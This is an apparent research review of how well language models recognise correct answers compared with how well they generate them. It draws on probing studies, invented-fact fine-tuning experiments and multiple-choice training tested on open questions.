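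The test therefore used only questions on which the model had already written a poor answer. Every reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in intermediate text before answering, picked the true answer between 71% and 84% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1, that is 0.42 to 0.68.

Much of this may be recognition of style. In many of the pairs, one answer was a real passage from the period and the other was a machine's imitation. Underwood and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, and it was right 88% of the time on new passages. In informal trials, frontier models were also very good at spotting machine-written answers. So a model could pick the true answer because that answer reads like human prose, without having learned anything more about the magazine's views.

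Most of the rejected answers were probably weak imitations of period writing rather than factual errors such as naming the wrong band. The recent reasoning models scored 92% to 98% on questions of knowledge and inference but only 61% to 72% on writing passages that fit a period.

For facts, the most detailed measurement is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a second model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then defined how well a model knows the answer, relative to some method S of scoring answers, as

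K = share of (correct, wrong) pairs in which S(correct) > S(wrong)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The researchers compared several choices of S. Some used only the model's outputs: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

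The probe ranked answers better than any of the output-based scores in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. An answer with a 0.3% probability has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so the model must have been very unlikely to write most of these answers.

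This is the pattern that Razin and colleagues proved possible, in which a correct answer ranks first but has almost no chance of being written. But the ranking comes from a probe trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, so it doesn't show that the model would have chosen correctly if asked. The probe also beat the "True" score, which measures something close to the model's own choice. The 40% gap is therefore between what the activations contain and everything the model outputs, including its judgements.

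*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason for caution about probes. It compared probes with the direct answers of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. On one set of true/false statements, GPT-J answered correctly 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. On a set of yes/no questions, GPT-J scored 61.8% and the probe 62.5%. Most of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that it was less confident when it was likely to be wrong. It was seldom confidently right where the model was confidently wrong.

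The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models had not. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on correct answers made its own outputs outperform the probe on two of the three datasets. This suggests that ordinary training can make a model's outputs reflect some of what a probe finds, although these tests only required the model to choose between two answers.

Calderon and colleagues ask about the same fact in several formats instead of using probes. Each open question about a fact from Wikipedia has a multiple-choice version, with three wrong options that match the right answer in type and theme. Models answered reversed open questions less well than direct ones, but they recognised the right option equally well in both directions. Frontier models had stored popular and obscure facts at rates within a few percentage points of each other, but the rates at which they could recall them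 often differed by more than 25 points. The study covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the difference between recognising and recalling facts also appears in large, recent models.

### How much the wrong options matter

A model's score at choosing answers depends on the wrong options as much as on the model. Jiang and colleagues replaced each model's wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to other questions, so that a question about a US state might list a singer as an option. The models then did much better at choosing answers than at writing them, though the models and questions were the same as before. Changing the wrong options also explains why West and colleagues could report either 100% or 19% for one model on one task.

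Published tests vary in the same way, though unintentionally. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick correct options without seeing the question, and found that newer tests were often easier to exploit than older ones. After correction for chance, the model's accuracy was 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on the harder MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro added more wrong options, which lowered the accuracy expected from guessing, but a language model wrote many of them, which apparently made the correct options easier to pick out. The model also scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a version that other researchers had cleaned up to remove such flaws.

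These figures show that the cues exist, but they don't show that models normally use them, because this model was trained specifically to exploit the options. Before that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question has better information to use.

Chandak and colleagues also compared the options a model picked on competition mathematics problems with the answers the same model wrote. In 85% of the cases where the two disagreed, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. The model would have truly recognised the right answer in some of these cases and found it by elimination, a lucky guess, or working backwards from the options in others, but the score does not separate them.

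### Subtracting the guesses

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) shows how much correct guesses alone can change the conclusion. It tests how language models, acting as tutors, respond to pupils who refuse a task, withdraw or become upset. In the writing version, the model writes a reply or a plan, and a judge checks it against methods that worked in published case studies. In the choosing version, the model picks the method that fits the case from four options. All 11 models scored higher at choosing than at writing. The last column below applies the standard correction for guessing to the choosing scores.

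| Model | Writing | Choosing | Choosing, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 63.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | 62.4 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.0 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.4 | 57.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.7 | 51.7 | 35.6 |

After the correction, 8 of the 11 models score higher at writing than at choosing. Even the corrected scores are not fully comparable, because a written reply could succeed by meeting any one of several alternative criteria (two or three on average), while only one of the four options counted as correct. The results also varied with the kind of answer required. When the task was to say what the tutor should do next, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher at writing (67.0%) than at choosing (63.2%) even before the correction. For plans covering several weeks, it scored 43.3% at writing and 62.7% at choosing.

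The sign of any of these differences cannot be taken as a fact about the model, because a difference between a multiple-choice score and a writing score means little unless the questions are the same, guessing has been accounted for and the standard for a correct answer is similar. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues meets these conditions best, but many of its answer lists omit the true answer. The forced choice in *Chronologic* has a known chance level and always includes the true answer, but style can give it away.

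### A model's own mistakes as distractors

A model's own wrong answer should be an unusually hard distractor for it, since the model wrote that answer instead of the right one. The wrong options in an exam question may be ones the model would never have written. The 71% to 84% in *Chronologic* is therefore more impressive than the same score against arbitrary distractors would be, leaving aside the help from style.

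There is evidence on the other side for facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines factual errors in 16 open models and finds that many start with a wrong token. When the researchers supplied only the first token of the correct answer, a large share of the errors disappeared. Because that token can hint at the rest of the answer, the researchers also tried wrong first tokens that led to the same type of answer and that the model had rated about as likely. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens than from these wrong ones, even when the correct token was not among their top candidates.

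Beating chance against matched distractors is a kind of recognition, but it did not help the models much on their own. When they searched over possible first characters without being told the answer, they gained little, because a model was usually more confident in its own wrong beginning than in the right one. In the Boardwalk example, a model might continue "O" with more confidence than a wrong letter it had thought equally likely, but still have more confidence in the "B" of Blur.

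The result also depends on how researchers determine a model's choice. *Chronologic* includes a second method that counts the listed answer to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. With this method, Qwen 2.5 72B chose the true answer in 8.8% of the questions that called for writing a passage. A modern model gives modern-sounding prose a higher probability, even when an older text is the right answer. Asking the model to state its choice avoids this problem, because it can then choose a text it would have been unlikely to write.

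### Reasoning helps writing as well as choosing

Underwood and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have changed how well models judge answers relative to how well they write them since the early studies. Jiang and colleagues added worked explanations to the examples in the judging prompt, but this made almost no difference. With explanations, the three Llama-2 chat models still scored 0.3 to 1.8 points lower on TriviaQA when choosing an answer than when writing one. But those models had not been specially trained to reason, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect in newer ones. The newer models are also stronger in other ways, and the early study had found that judgement improved with a model's capability.

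Better reasoning does not have to widen the gap between recognising an answer and writing it, because a model can also reason before it writes. Calderon and colleagues ran each of their models with and without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and reversed questions, where direct recall was weakest. If reasoning helps a model retrieve a stored answer, it narrows the gap without any further training. A fair test of multiple-choice training therefore has to include an untrained model that is allowed to reason before it answers.

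### Skills leave visible mistakes, facts often don't

In the tasks where models judged well, the answer often contains evidence about its own quality. Underwood and colleagues noticed that models imitating nineteenth-century novels tend to use too many archaic words and make the female characters exaggeratedly pious. A model can detect these flaws when it rereads the passage, even though it didn't avoid them while writing. It can likewise detect a faulty step in a mathematical solution it has written.

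A wrong fact usually has no such flaw. "Blur" is as fluent as "Oasis" and names a real British band, so only stored knowledge can rule it out. A good score on judging essays, tutoring or historical prose is therefore weak evidence that the same model can judge facts. The studies by Gekhman, Calderon and their colleagues are more relevant to factual answers, because they give the model no text to work from except the question and the candidate answers.

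The distinction also affects what a developer could gain from training. If a model recognises flaws it could have avoided, training might teach it to apply the same standards while writing. If it recognises a fact it did not write, training would have to make that fact easier to recall, or improve recall in a way that also helps with facts outside the training set.

### From something to recall to a reason to train

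The measurements indicate that models contain information that training on choices could draw on. Frontier models recognise facts in multiple-choice questions that they don't reliably recall, and the activations of smaller models contain information about correct answers that their outputs miss. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's most probable answer. A further 40% gain was out of reach because the model had never written the correct answers, though the probe would have ranked them first. Those figures describe small models on deliberately difficult questions, but they suggest that improving recall could matter more than choosing better among answers the model already writes.

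How often a model recognises correct answers can stay almost constant while how often it writes them changes a great deal. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered a model's exact-match score on a set of open TriviaQA questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, but barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Part of the drop may come from changes in wording, since exact match penalises them and the first token of the correct answer stayed near the top of the model's ranking. Even so, multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the large drop in exact-match score.

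Training on choices might instead raise the multiple-choice score without changing the written answers. Measuring a model without training it further can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers need to control what the model has seen, train it on choices, and then test it without the options.

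## Experiments with invented facts: recognition comes before recall

Few people know how often a large model has read that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. If the model recognises the answer but doesn't recall it, the cause could be too few exposures, unhelpful wording or something later in training. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts. A made-up person or disease appears nowhere in the earlier training data, so the experimenters control which sentences about it the model sees, how often it sees them and what comes afterwards. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give a second reason to use invented facts. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have read that exact question with its answer, which can't have happened with an invented person.

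### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre used invented facts to study the generation–discrimination gap, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it writes them. They argue that researchers have used this term for at least three different phenomena.

In a factual gap, a model recognises a fact that it can't recall. Researchers can trace both abilities to particular training sentences and grade both objectively. A computational gap appears where finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with the routes through networks that Razin and colleagues tested. Grading is still easy, but the skill draws on examples scattered throughout the training data. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers better writing than it can produce, and quality can't be measured objectively. The imitations of nineteenth-century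 prose that Underwood and colleagues studied mostly belong here. Davidson and colleagues also use this division to argue that West and colleagues seemed to find the opposite of a gap because their tasks were of a different kind.

For factual gaps, they define two quantities. A fact consists of a subject x, a relation r and a correct answer y*. The generative utility is the average probability of writing the correct answer:

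U_G = E[ P(y* | x, r) ]

For judging, they imagine a user who proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The user proposes a wrong answer ỹ with probability α and the correct one otherwise. The verification utility is

U_V = E[ (1 − α) P(yes | x, r, y*) + α P(no | x, r, ỹ) ]

A model could do well on this measure by always giving the more common verdict, so they subtract what that strategy would earn:

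U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

If only one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that always says yes is right 90% of the time, so a useful judge has to do better than 90%. The experiments set α, the share of proposals that are wrong, to 0.5. When a model checks its own answers instead of a user's, α is its own error rate, 1 − U_G. As with distractors, the result also depends on how plausible the wrong answer ỹ is.

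### One fact through three phases of training

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and used the resulting 1,500 sentences to fine-tune four families of open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes each, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained only statements, with no open questions about the facts or proposed answers to judge, so neither test had the advantage of a familiar format.

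After each pass through the data, the researchers asked each model for the cure and also asked whether a proposed cure was correct. All the models learned to judge the facts before they could write them. For a while, their judgements were well above chance but their written answers were almost never right. The gap then narrowed as both scores approached their maximum, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

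Lucky guesses can't explain this result, because a model that guessed on every true/false question would score at chance. The choice of wrong answers may explain part of it. The control questions pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria, and they show that the models hadn't simply learned to answer "true" whenever Hoibalbali appeared. But a model can reject that pairing because of what it had already learned about malaria, and it might do worse if it had to choose between two invented drugs for the same invented disease.

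In the second phase, the models continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Their ability to write the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. The ability to judge held up best in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model may therefore still partly store a fact it seems to have forgotten, which matters for efforts to improve access to stored facts.

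In the third phase, the researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in every paraphrase and trained the models on the new sentences. The models began writing the new answer and almost stopped writing the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

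Distractors could be useful here. A preference pair with the new answer preferred and the old one rejected would contain the information that the new sentences lacked. The study did not test this.

### Basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training data of commercial models, so they looked for facts that get very different amounts of press coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong answers were close to the right ones, with the index value off by up to 2%, the score off by up to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers different.

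The results followed the same order as those for the invented facts. For the least-covered events, the models could neither write nor judge the answers. With more coverage they could judge better than they could write, and with the most coverage they did both well. The models reached this last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle. At low reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 wrote the correct score for 50% of them, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and ask the model to judge both answers. If Alice is right, the model would accept only her score in 70% of cases, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. These figures come from multiplying the separate rates, so they assume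 that the model's two judgements are independent.

Correcting for chance narrows the gap on these games but doesn't remove it. The average of 80% and 88% is 84%, which becomes 0.68 after correction, compared with 0.50 for writing. Across all three datasets, however, the correction removes almost all of the gap. The last column applies it to the averages that Davidson and colleagues report.

| Model | Writing | Judging | Judging, corrected for chance |
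|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would judge 72.5% of proposals correctly, almost exactly GPT 5.4's score. The averages therefore give little evidence that these models recognise facts they can't write. Better evidence comes from facts with moderate coverage, such as the 2013 games, and from the invented facts.

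More reasoning did not close the gap between writing and judging. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4's effort from low to medium, its writing score stayed at 0.45 and its judging score rose from 0.73 to 0.75. It accepted more true statements (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61% instead of 64%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores barely changed. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning improved recall, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than medium effort with low. The kind of fact may also matter. A model can work towards a band's name from its city, members or rivals, but it has very few such clues to the closing value of a share index on a particular day.

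The models also declined to answer some open questions, but none ever declined to judge a proposed answer. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, declined most of the open questions about the less-covered events. So a model that admits ignorance in one format won't necessarily do so in another.

Finally, Davidson and colleagues looked for the multi-verse state in facts that change every week, using the Billboard chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a song held a particular rank in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. In a statistical model of the results, the odds of a correct rejection were about 40% lower for the song from the nearby week. This is consistent with the result of the experiment with changed facts, but a song from a nearby week is also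 a harder distractor.

### A high multiple-choice score can come too early

If recognition comes first and lasts longest, a model can score well on multiple-choice questions about facts that it can't yet write. A developer who stops training when the score levels off may then stop too early. This is an inference, because Davidson and colleagues tested true/false judgements, not multiple choice.

Experiments that did use multiple choice give further reason for caution. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, along with questions about them. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents. Training on the documents raised models' scores on four-option versions of these questions. But when they trained a model on documents about two-thirds of the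 events, its score on questions about the other third rose almost as much. Much of the gain therefore didn't require learning the particular fact being tested. The model may have learned what answers in this invented world tend to look like, or the documents about different events may have overlapped.

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others put the description first ("The composer of… is called Uriah Hawthorne"). The researchers then asked for either the name or the description, in both multiple-choice and open questions. The table gives the range of scores across the models, in per cent. Chance is 25% on multiple choice, and the open scores measure the share of the reference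 answer's words that appear in the reply.

| Training sentence | Question asks for | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name first | Name | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | Description | 5–11 | 24–28 |
| Description first | Name | 85–94 | 22–31 |

The second row is the clearest case of recognition without recall. All the options came from the same set of training sentences, so the models couldn't succeed by picking the only familiar name. But recognition doesn't always come before recall. In the last row, the models could write the name when asked directly but did little better than chance at picking it from a list.

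Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to the models' habit of starting from names. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name, even if the training sentences had put the description first. A model that has learned to go from names to descriptions can take each name on the list, recall its description and compare that with the question. An open question that asks for the name gives it no names to start from. If a model has learned only to go from descriptions to names, starting from the listed names doesn't help it recall the right descriptions. For example, one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony that its training data credited to Uriah Hawthorne, and then chose Pendleton.

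A multiple-choice question and its open version can use the same fact in opposite directions. Training on multiple-choice questions might then strengthen a model's ability to get from the options back to the question, which doesn't help when it has to answer without options. Lin and colleagues trained only on statements, so their results make this plausible but don't test it.

### Which formats teach a fact that models can use elsewhere

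If statements alone can leave a fact hard to recall, the format of the training data should matter. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts about real and fictional people, companies, animals and plants. They compared five training formats with roughly the same amount of text per fact: question–answer pairs, longer conversations containing such a pair, role play in which the model answered as the person concerned, problems whose worked solution used the fact, and Wikipedia-style articles. They then tested each of nearly 700 fine-tuned models on six tasks: direct questions, conversational questions, role-play questions, filling in a blank in an article, completing an article, and reasoning problems.

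Models generally did best when the test resembled the training. Training on question–answer pairs helped on a wider range of tests, coming close to the best result on all of them except reasoning. It prepared models to complete articles better than training on articles did. Training on articles carried over poorly to other tests, especially direct questions. Training on worked problems gave the best results on reasoning problems but weak ones on direct questions. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, and accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000.

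Zhao and colleagues did not use multiple choice in training or testing. They could easily have added it, because they had invented the facts in mutually exclusive pairs. For example, a fictional referee had shown either 317 or 305 yellow cards.

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, used 126 real facts about events in 2024, which took place after most of their models' training data ended. They taught each fact as a question with its answer, a sentence with a blank, a French sentence to translate into English, or a text to convert into JSON, a structured data format. The models then answered reworded direct questions and broader questions that required applying the fact. The averages below are for the five models in the main comparison.

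| Training format | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 53% | 24% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 34% | 15% |
| Text to JSON | 20% | 16% |
| Translation | 16% | 12% |

Before question–answer training, most models answered 5–10% of the direct questions correctly. The training carried over well to new wordings of the same question but much less well to broader uses. Again, neither the training nor the tests included multiple-choice questions.

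Jan and colleagues conclude that a model retains more when the task requires comprehension, but it may simply retain more when it can't copy the answer from the prompt. In translation and conversion to JSON, the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can produce the right output without storing anything. Questions and fill-in-the-blank tasks leave out the answer, so the model can lower its loss only by storing it. Multiple choice would fall in between, because the options contain the answer but the model still has to know which one it is.

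The results also depend on which words the training loss covers. *Believe It or Not* (2025) taught models false facts through invented chats. These worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it covered only the assistant's replies, as is usual. Davidson and colleagues first trained only on replies to questions about how an invented cure and disease were related. This gave weak results, so they trained on the bare statements instead. The question–answer pairs of Zhao and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their answers restated the whole fact ("Nadeem Faraz has cited 10 different authors as influences").

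A model trained only on an answer letter, such as "B", gets neither advantage. These experiments suggest that training on letters alone would be an inefficient way to teach new facts, though none of them measured this.

### Learning to retrieve facts about other people

Training on questions can also help with facts that the questions never mention. Allen-Zhu and Li created short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, then asked open questions about the other half. When they mixed the biographies and questions from the start of training, the models answered 86.6% of the open questions correctly.

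*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) reports only 9.7% accuracy when the questions came after the biographies and each person had one biography. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in varying order. Tests of the models' internal activations suggest that the model linked each detail to the person's name when the biographies varied, but tied it to the surrounding text, which a question doesn't repeat, when there was only one.

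Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, made the same comparison between mixed and two-stage training in already pretrained models. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's results of 88.6% and 9.7% as their starting point. In their own experiment with 10,000 invented people, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7% after mixed training and 35.9% after two-stage training. Both versions could reproduce over 97% of the details in the biographies and answer over 98% of the questions used in training, so they differed in how well they could access the facts rather than in whether they had stored them. After two-stage training, the model recalled 79% of birth dates, which came first in each biography, but only 16% of employers, which came fifth. Mixed training raised these figures to 89% and 65%.

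Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal state when it read a biography with its state when it read a question about the same detail. After mixed training, the two states were usually similar, and the model could recall the fact from either the biography or the question. After two-stage training, the states often differed, and recall failed. These experiments tested whether models could answer open questions about facts learned from statements, with no multiple choice in the training or the tests.

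Varied wording also helps models apply facts and combine them. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on the same statement could recall and paraphrase the fact, but it lagged when it had to apply the fact or combine it with others. More repetition did not consistently help. Training on restatements, questions and implications cut the lag to 3–4 percentage points.

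The training method can matter even when the data stays the same. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) found that facts taught by supervised fine-tuning carried over poorly to question forms not used in training. A method that added reinforcement learning carried over better, while further supervised training on the same data did not. The reinforcement-learning method was also better at overriding a model's earlier beliefs, which plain statements failed to do in the experiments of Davidson and colleagues, but it used more computation.

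Researchers could adapt the biography experiments to test multiple-choice training directly. They would replace the open questions about the first half of the people with multiple-choice ones, then ask open questions about the second half. Any gain over a model trained on biographies alone could not come from new facts in the questions. None of these studies included that experiment, so the nearest evidence comes from training on real exam questions in several formats.

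## Supervised training on multiple-choice questions, tested on open questions

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether practice at choosing answers carries over to writing them. They trained a model on thousands of multiple-choice exam questions, then tested it on different exam questions without options. The model improved at multiple choice, but its open answers didn't improve. Training in four formats did improve its open answers, but that training included open questions.

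### The same exam questions in four formats

The 11,842 questions came from six Chinese and English exam benchmarks. Language models rewrote each one in four formats (multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open), with three wordings of each, for a total of 142,104 prompts. One model wrote each version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth decided when the reviewers disagreed. People who checked a sample judged that about 98% of the rewrites kept the original meaning and 92% kept the intended answer, so the answer key may be wrong for roughly one in twelve.

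Before any rewriting, the researchers set aside 2,366 questions for testing and kept 9,476 for training. All twelve versions of a question stayed on the same side of the split, so a model couldn't pass the open test by remembering a letter or an option from training. However, MMLU-Pro takes some of its questions from MMLU, and both are among the six sources, so the same question could appear on both sides unless someone removed the duplicates first.

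The main experiments fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. In the full version, the model trained on all twelve prompts for every question, about 114,000 prompts. Two smaller mixes had about 54,000 prompts each, with 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. One mix chose the 30% at random. The other chose the questions on which the model's accuracy before fine-tuning varied most between formats, such as one it always answered correctly with options and never without them.

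The control used only multiple-choice prompts, repeated until it also had about 54,000. It is a fair but imperfect match for the two mixes, which added new prompts where the control repeated old ones. The full version had twice as much training, so the control is not a fair match for it.

### Better choices, unchanged open answers

The table gives the percentage of test questions that GLM4-9B solved in each format. A question counts as solved if the model got at least two of its three wordings right.

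| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 |
| 30% in four formats, random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| 30% in four formats, targeted | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| All in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points, more than any other condition. The open score changed by 0.03 points, which is less than one question out of 2,366. Even the true/false score rose by less than a point, although that task also involves selecting an answer.

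The fill-in-the-blank score fell by 2.2 points. The model may have lost some access to facts, or it may sometimes have put a letter in the blank after training on thousands of examples in which the right reply was a letter. Liu and colleagues don't break down the errors, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

With the same amount of training, the two mixes beat the control on written answers, by about 4 points on open questions and 5 to 6 on fill-in-the-blank. Liu and colleagues conclude that variety of format matters more than volume, which seems right for this comparison. But all three successful conditions trained on open questions. None trained only on multiple choice and true/false together, and none trained only on open questions. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the selection tasks contributed to the better open answers.

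### Counting questions across formats

Liu and colleagues mostly discuss three other scores, which they compute question by question:

- pass@4 is the share of questions the model solves in at least one of the four formats.
- pass⁴ is the share it solves in all four.
- Cross-format robustness is pass⁴ divided by pass@4, the share of solvable questions that the model solves in every format.

If a model picks Oasis from the list and judges statements about the Boardwalk gig correctly, but writes "Blur" when given no options, the question counts towards pass@4 but not pass⁴. A model that solves two of ten questions in every format, five in only some and three in none has a pass@4 of 70%, a pass⁴ of 20% and a robustness of 2/7, or 29%.

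Guessing can make pass@4 very high. At the guessing rates given earlier for the two-out-of-three rule (50% on true/false and 15.6% with four options), the chance of passing in at least one of the two formats is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.156) = 0.578

so a model that knows nothing would "solve" about 58% of the questions. With ten options the figure is still 51%. Guessing barely affects pass⁴, because a model with no knowledge almost never writes the right answer.

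Another problem with pass@4 is that it rewards inconsistency. A model that solves half the questions in each of two formats scores 50% if it solves the same half in both, and 100% if it solves opposite halves. Pass@4 can therefore rise because the model's successes have spread over more questions, without much improvement in its accuracy in any format.

The next table gives the three scores in whole per cent for each model the researchers trained.

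| Model | Training | pass@4 | pass⁴ | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | None | 77 | 12 | 16 |
| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice only | 82 | 12 | 15 |
| GLM4-9B | 30% in four formats, random | 90 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM4-9B | All in four formats | 92 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice only | 75 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% in four formats, random | 89 | 13 | 15 |
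| Llama-3.1-8B | All in four formats | 90 | 13 | 15 |
| GLM4-32B | None | 90 | 26 | 29 |
| GLM4-32B | 30% in four formats, targeted | 91 | 28 | 31 |
| GLM4-32B | All in four formats | 93 | 31 | 33 |

An untrained Llama-3.1-70B, included for reference, had a pass@4 of 74%, lower than that of the trained 8-billion-parameter model. If pass@4 measured knowledge, this would mean that the smaller model came to know more than one almost nine times its size after a single pass through exam questions. The larger model stayed ahead on pass⁴, with 15% against 13%.

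Multiple-choice training didn't lower pass⁴ in either model that received it. Robustness fell in both because the models now solved more questions in at least one format, which made the denominator larger, so the drop doesn't show that the training was harmful.

A higher pass⁴ doesn't prove that a model writes better answers either. Before training, GLM4-9B solved 26.6% of the questions in open form but only 12.1% in all four forms, so it failed at least one other form of more than half the questions it could answer openly. Better true/false answers alone could turn many of those failures into full passes. Liu and colleagues report only the combined scores for Llama-3.1-8B and GLM4-32B, so the doubling of Llama's pass⁴ is consistent with better written answers but doesn't establish that they improved.

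### How much a partial mix recovers

The combined scores also overstate how much the 30% mixes improve written answers. Liu and colleagues calculate that the random mix recovered 88% of the full version's gain in pass@4, and the targeted mix 75% of its gain in pass⁴. On open answers, both mixes recovered a little over half of the gain (about 4 points out of 7.6). On fill-in-the-blank questions, the random mix recovered 41% and the targeted mix 47%. A developer who cares about written answers would get noticeably more from rewriting everything.

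Choosing questions by how inconsistently the model answered them made little difference to results on the written formats. It raised GLM4-9B's pass⁴ slightly at every mix size from 10% to 30%, but on Llama-3.1-8B the best random mix beat the best targeted mix on both pass⁴ and robustness.

The researchers also tested GLM4-9B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that mostly test reasoning. Multiple-choice training gave the best scores on its multiple-choice and true/false questions and the worst on its open questions (22.3%, compared with 23.4% for the untrained model and 24.6% after full training). The pattern is the same as before, but the differences on open questions are small, and the tasks do little to measure factual recall.

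### How far to trust the null result

Liu and colleagues report one score per condition, without repeated training runs or error bars. If the two open scores came from independent samples of 2,366 questions, sampling error alone would give their difference a 95% margin of about 2.5 points. That margin is probably narrower because both models answered the same questions, but variation between training runs would widen it. So the experiment rules out a large benefit from multiple-choice training, but not a gain of one or two points. By the same rough calculation, the 2.2-point drop on fill-in-the-blank questions could be chance, while the mixes' 4-point advantage on open questions is less likely to be.

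Training was light. Each model made one pass through its training data at a learning rate of one in a million, or about 840 updates for the control. This was enough to change its multiple-choice answers, so a failure to train doesn't fully explain the null result. Longer training might have produced some transfer, or it might have further damaged performance on the written formats.

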